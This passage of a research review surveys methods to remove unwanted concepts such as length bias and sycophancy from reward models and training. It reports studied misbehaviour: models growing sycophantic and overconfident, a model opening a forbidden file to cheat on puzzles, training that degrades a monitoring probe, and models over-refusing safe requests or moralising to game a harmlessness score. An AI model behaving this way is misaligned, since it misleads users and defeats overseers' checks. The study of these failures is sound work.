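| Method | Better response longer | Better response shorter | All pairs |
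|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Fixed neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |
| Simple penalty on length | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids a trade-off between the two kinds of pair, but it hardly changed anything on this model. A length penalty, which subtracts a small amount per character, removed much of the bias. In the next stage, the ranking of the two methods depended on whether win rates were corrected for length. When the researchers used the edited reward model to choose training data for Llama-3-8B, the resulting model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 49.7% to 51.2%, while the length penalty lowered it to 46.9%. After the correction, the length penalty was ahead, with 44.0% against 39.5% for the edited reward model.

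### When removing one bias strengthens another

A simple length penalty can do harm that a benchmark for reward models doesn't detect. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning and subtracted λ from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. As they raised λ from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score a confident tone higher, so sounding confident was probably the easiest way to gain reward once longer responses were penalised.

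They call this reward bias substitution and prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish it from a real improvement. This holds even if the score includes the true quality of every response in the set, because training leads the model to write responses outside the set. The proof constructs several starting models for which the score is identical, although training improves some and harms others.

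Their remedy is to train a model with the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to pick the best of several samples, and then measure quality and other likely biases in the resulting text. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed was reported in enough detail to rule out substitution, and five lowered quality in at least one setting. This criticism applies equally to causal and correlational methods, because a researcher who correctly removes the effect of length on reward has not removed the effect of confidence.

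### Sycophancy that no single example shows

Counterfactual pairs and reweighting both require someone to recognise the unwanted attribute in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where that seems impossible. The open model OLMo 3 becomes much more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, and six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses produced at least as much sycophancy.

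The likely cause is which models wrote the responses. In most of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic. Training on the contrast may teach OLMo to resemble the larger model in general, including in ways that don't appear in these responses. Authorship is therefore the confounder, and reweighting the pairs can't correct for it because the larger model wrote the preferred response in nearly all of them.

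In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe several ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted concept. A developer can filter the data, subtract a score for the concept from the reward, ask for the concept in the prompt during training (*inoculation prompting*), or steer the model towards it with a vector during training. In the last two methods, the prompt or vector already produces the concept, so training changes the weights less to produce it, and the developer removes the prompt or vector afterwards. They argue that all four methods subtract one term from a sum of rewards for separate concepts.

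They tested the interventions by planting traits such as excessive formality and overconfidence in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. The interventions reduced most of the traits substantially, though filtering individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits. However, the sum assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, so it doesn't show what happens when an unwanted concept and a wanted one always occur together. The planted traits were also visible in the examples, unlike OLMo's sycophancy.

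### Penalising what a model relies on

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what a model *expresses* and what it *relies on*. A model that screens job applications may recognise an applicant's gender, but its score shouldn't depend on gender. A model has to rely on recognising harmful requests to refuse them, but it shouldn't write harmful text. A developer shapes expression by subtracting a score for the concept from the reward. Shaping reliance requires access to the computation, because reliance means that the output would change if the concept did.

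For preference training, let s be the margin by which the model favours the preferred response, h the activation at a chosen layer and v a unit direction for sycophancy. The penalty that worked best uses

ν = (∇s · v)(v · h)

and adds λ times the average of ν² to the training loss. The factor v · h is the amount of sycophancy in the activation, and ∇s · v is the sensitivity of the margin to it. Their product estimates how much of the margin would disappear if the developer removed the activation's component along v. This is attribution patching again, now as something to minimise. The direction itself is a difference in means, the kind that also worked best for their bird classifier, so the method combines a correlational direction with a causal penalty.

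They applied it to OLMo-3-7B, training on about 125,000 of the pairs written by the two Qwen models. To get v, they used conversations in which the model answered correctly and the user then objected. They subtracted the average activation on replies that kept the answer from the average on replies that gave it up, and recomputed v every ten training steps. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and the model kept ordinary DPO's gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, but the result for the largest model is less certain because ordinary DPO had increased its sycophancy by a smaller amount.

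Filtering, inoculation prompting, and subtracting a score from the reward did no better than lowering the learning rate. They reduced sycophancy only to the extent that the model learned less of everything. Steering the model towards sycophancy during training worked fairly well.

So control was possible without identifying the confounder or modeling how it produced the examples. It's less clear that the penalty succeeded because it limited reliance on the concept. Other penalties on reliance, including one that swaps the sycophancy component between examples, failed on the same task, and they should have helped too if reliance were all that mattered. Fel and colleagues suspect that the successful penalty and steering both work because they strongly change the direction of the training updates.

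### Removing the concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach to steering towards the unwanted concept. Like amnesic probing, it projects the concept's directions out of the activations, but it does this during training, in both the forward and backward passes. The model therefore has to fit the training data without using those directions. The reliance penalty, by contrast, leaves the concept in the activations and discourages the output from depending on it.

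*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared ablation with other training methods in nine settings, each with one trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. In one setting, the data taught the model to answer in French and to give dangerous advice about extreme sports. On average, ablation was worse than inoculation prompting or steering towards the unwanted trait at balancing learning the wanted trait against avoiding the unwanted one. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting in three settings where a prompt couldn't produce the unwanted trait.

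The best balance came from the paper's own method, which attaches a small add-on that already has the unwanted trait and removes the add-on after training. The confidence intervals were wide and the rankings varied between settings, so the comparison doesn't rule out ablation for a particular problem. It didn't include the reliance penalty.

### Whether the concept remains readable

Training against a concept can also make it harder to monitor. In the 7-billion-parameter sycophancy run, the original direction became worse at distinguishing replies that gave in from those that did not, with its AUROC falling from 0.981 to 0.931. The AUROC of a newly trained linear probe stayed at 1, which is reassuring, but the test was not demanding because the replies came from only ten templates, such as "I stand corrected."

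A probe can lose much more accuracy if training can alter the activations it reads. Fel and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B an arithmetic puzzle and told it not to open a file containing the target number. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in all of them. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this behavior, and the model solved 96% to 98% of puzzles honestly. When they used the score only as a reward, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90. When they also let gradients pass through the probe, which allows training to lower the score without changing the text, it fell to 0.57. In both cases, a new linear probe reached at least 0.97.

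Even when training can't alter a score directly, a model can learn to write text that exploits it. Another experiment used a direction in a frozen copy of the model to reward harmless answers. Harmfulness on a standard test fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, they produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless.

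Fel and colleagues found that a concept can survive ablation in a small network. They removed the direction that carried an unwanted input and continued training. Because the input still helped with the task, the layers below the ablation began to encode it along other directions. When they recomputed and removed the direction at least every ten steps, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4% of the variation in the input, but a nonlinear probe could explain 99%. The network's accuracy was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806. Checking only with a linear probe would therefore have suggested that the concept was gone, although the network was still using it.
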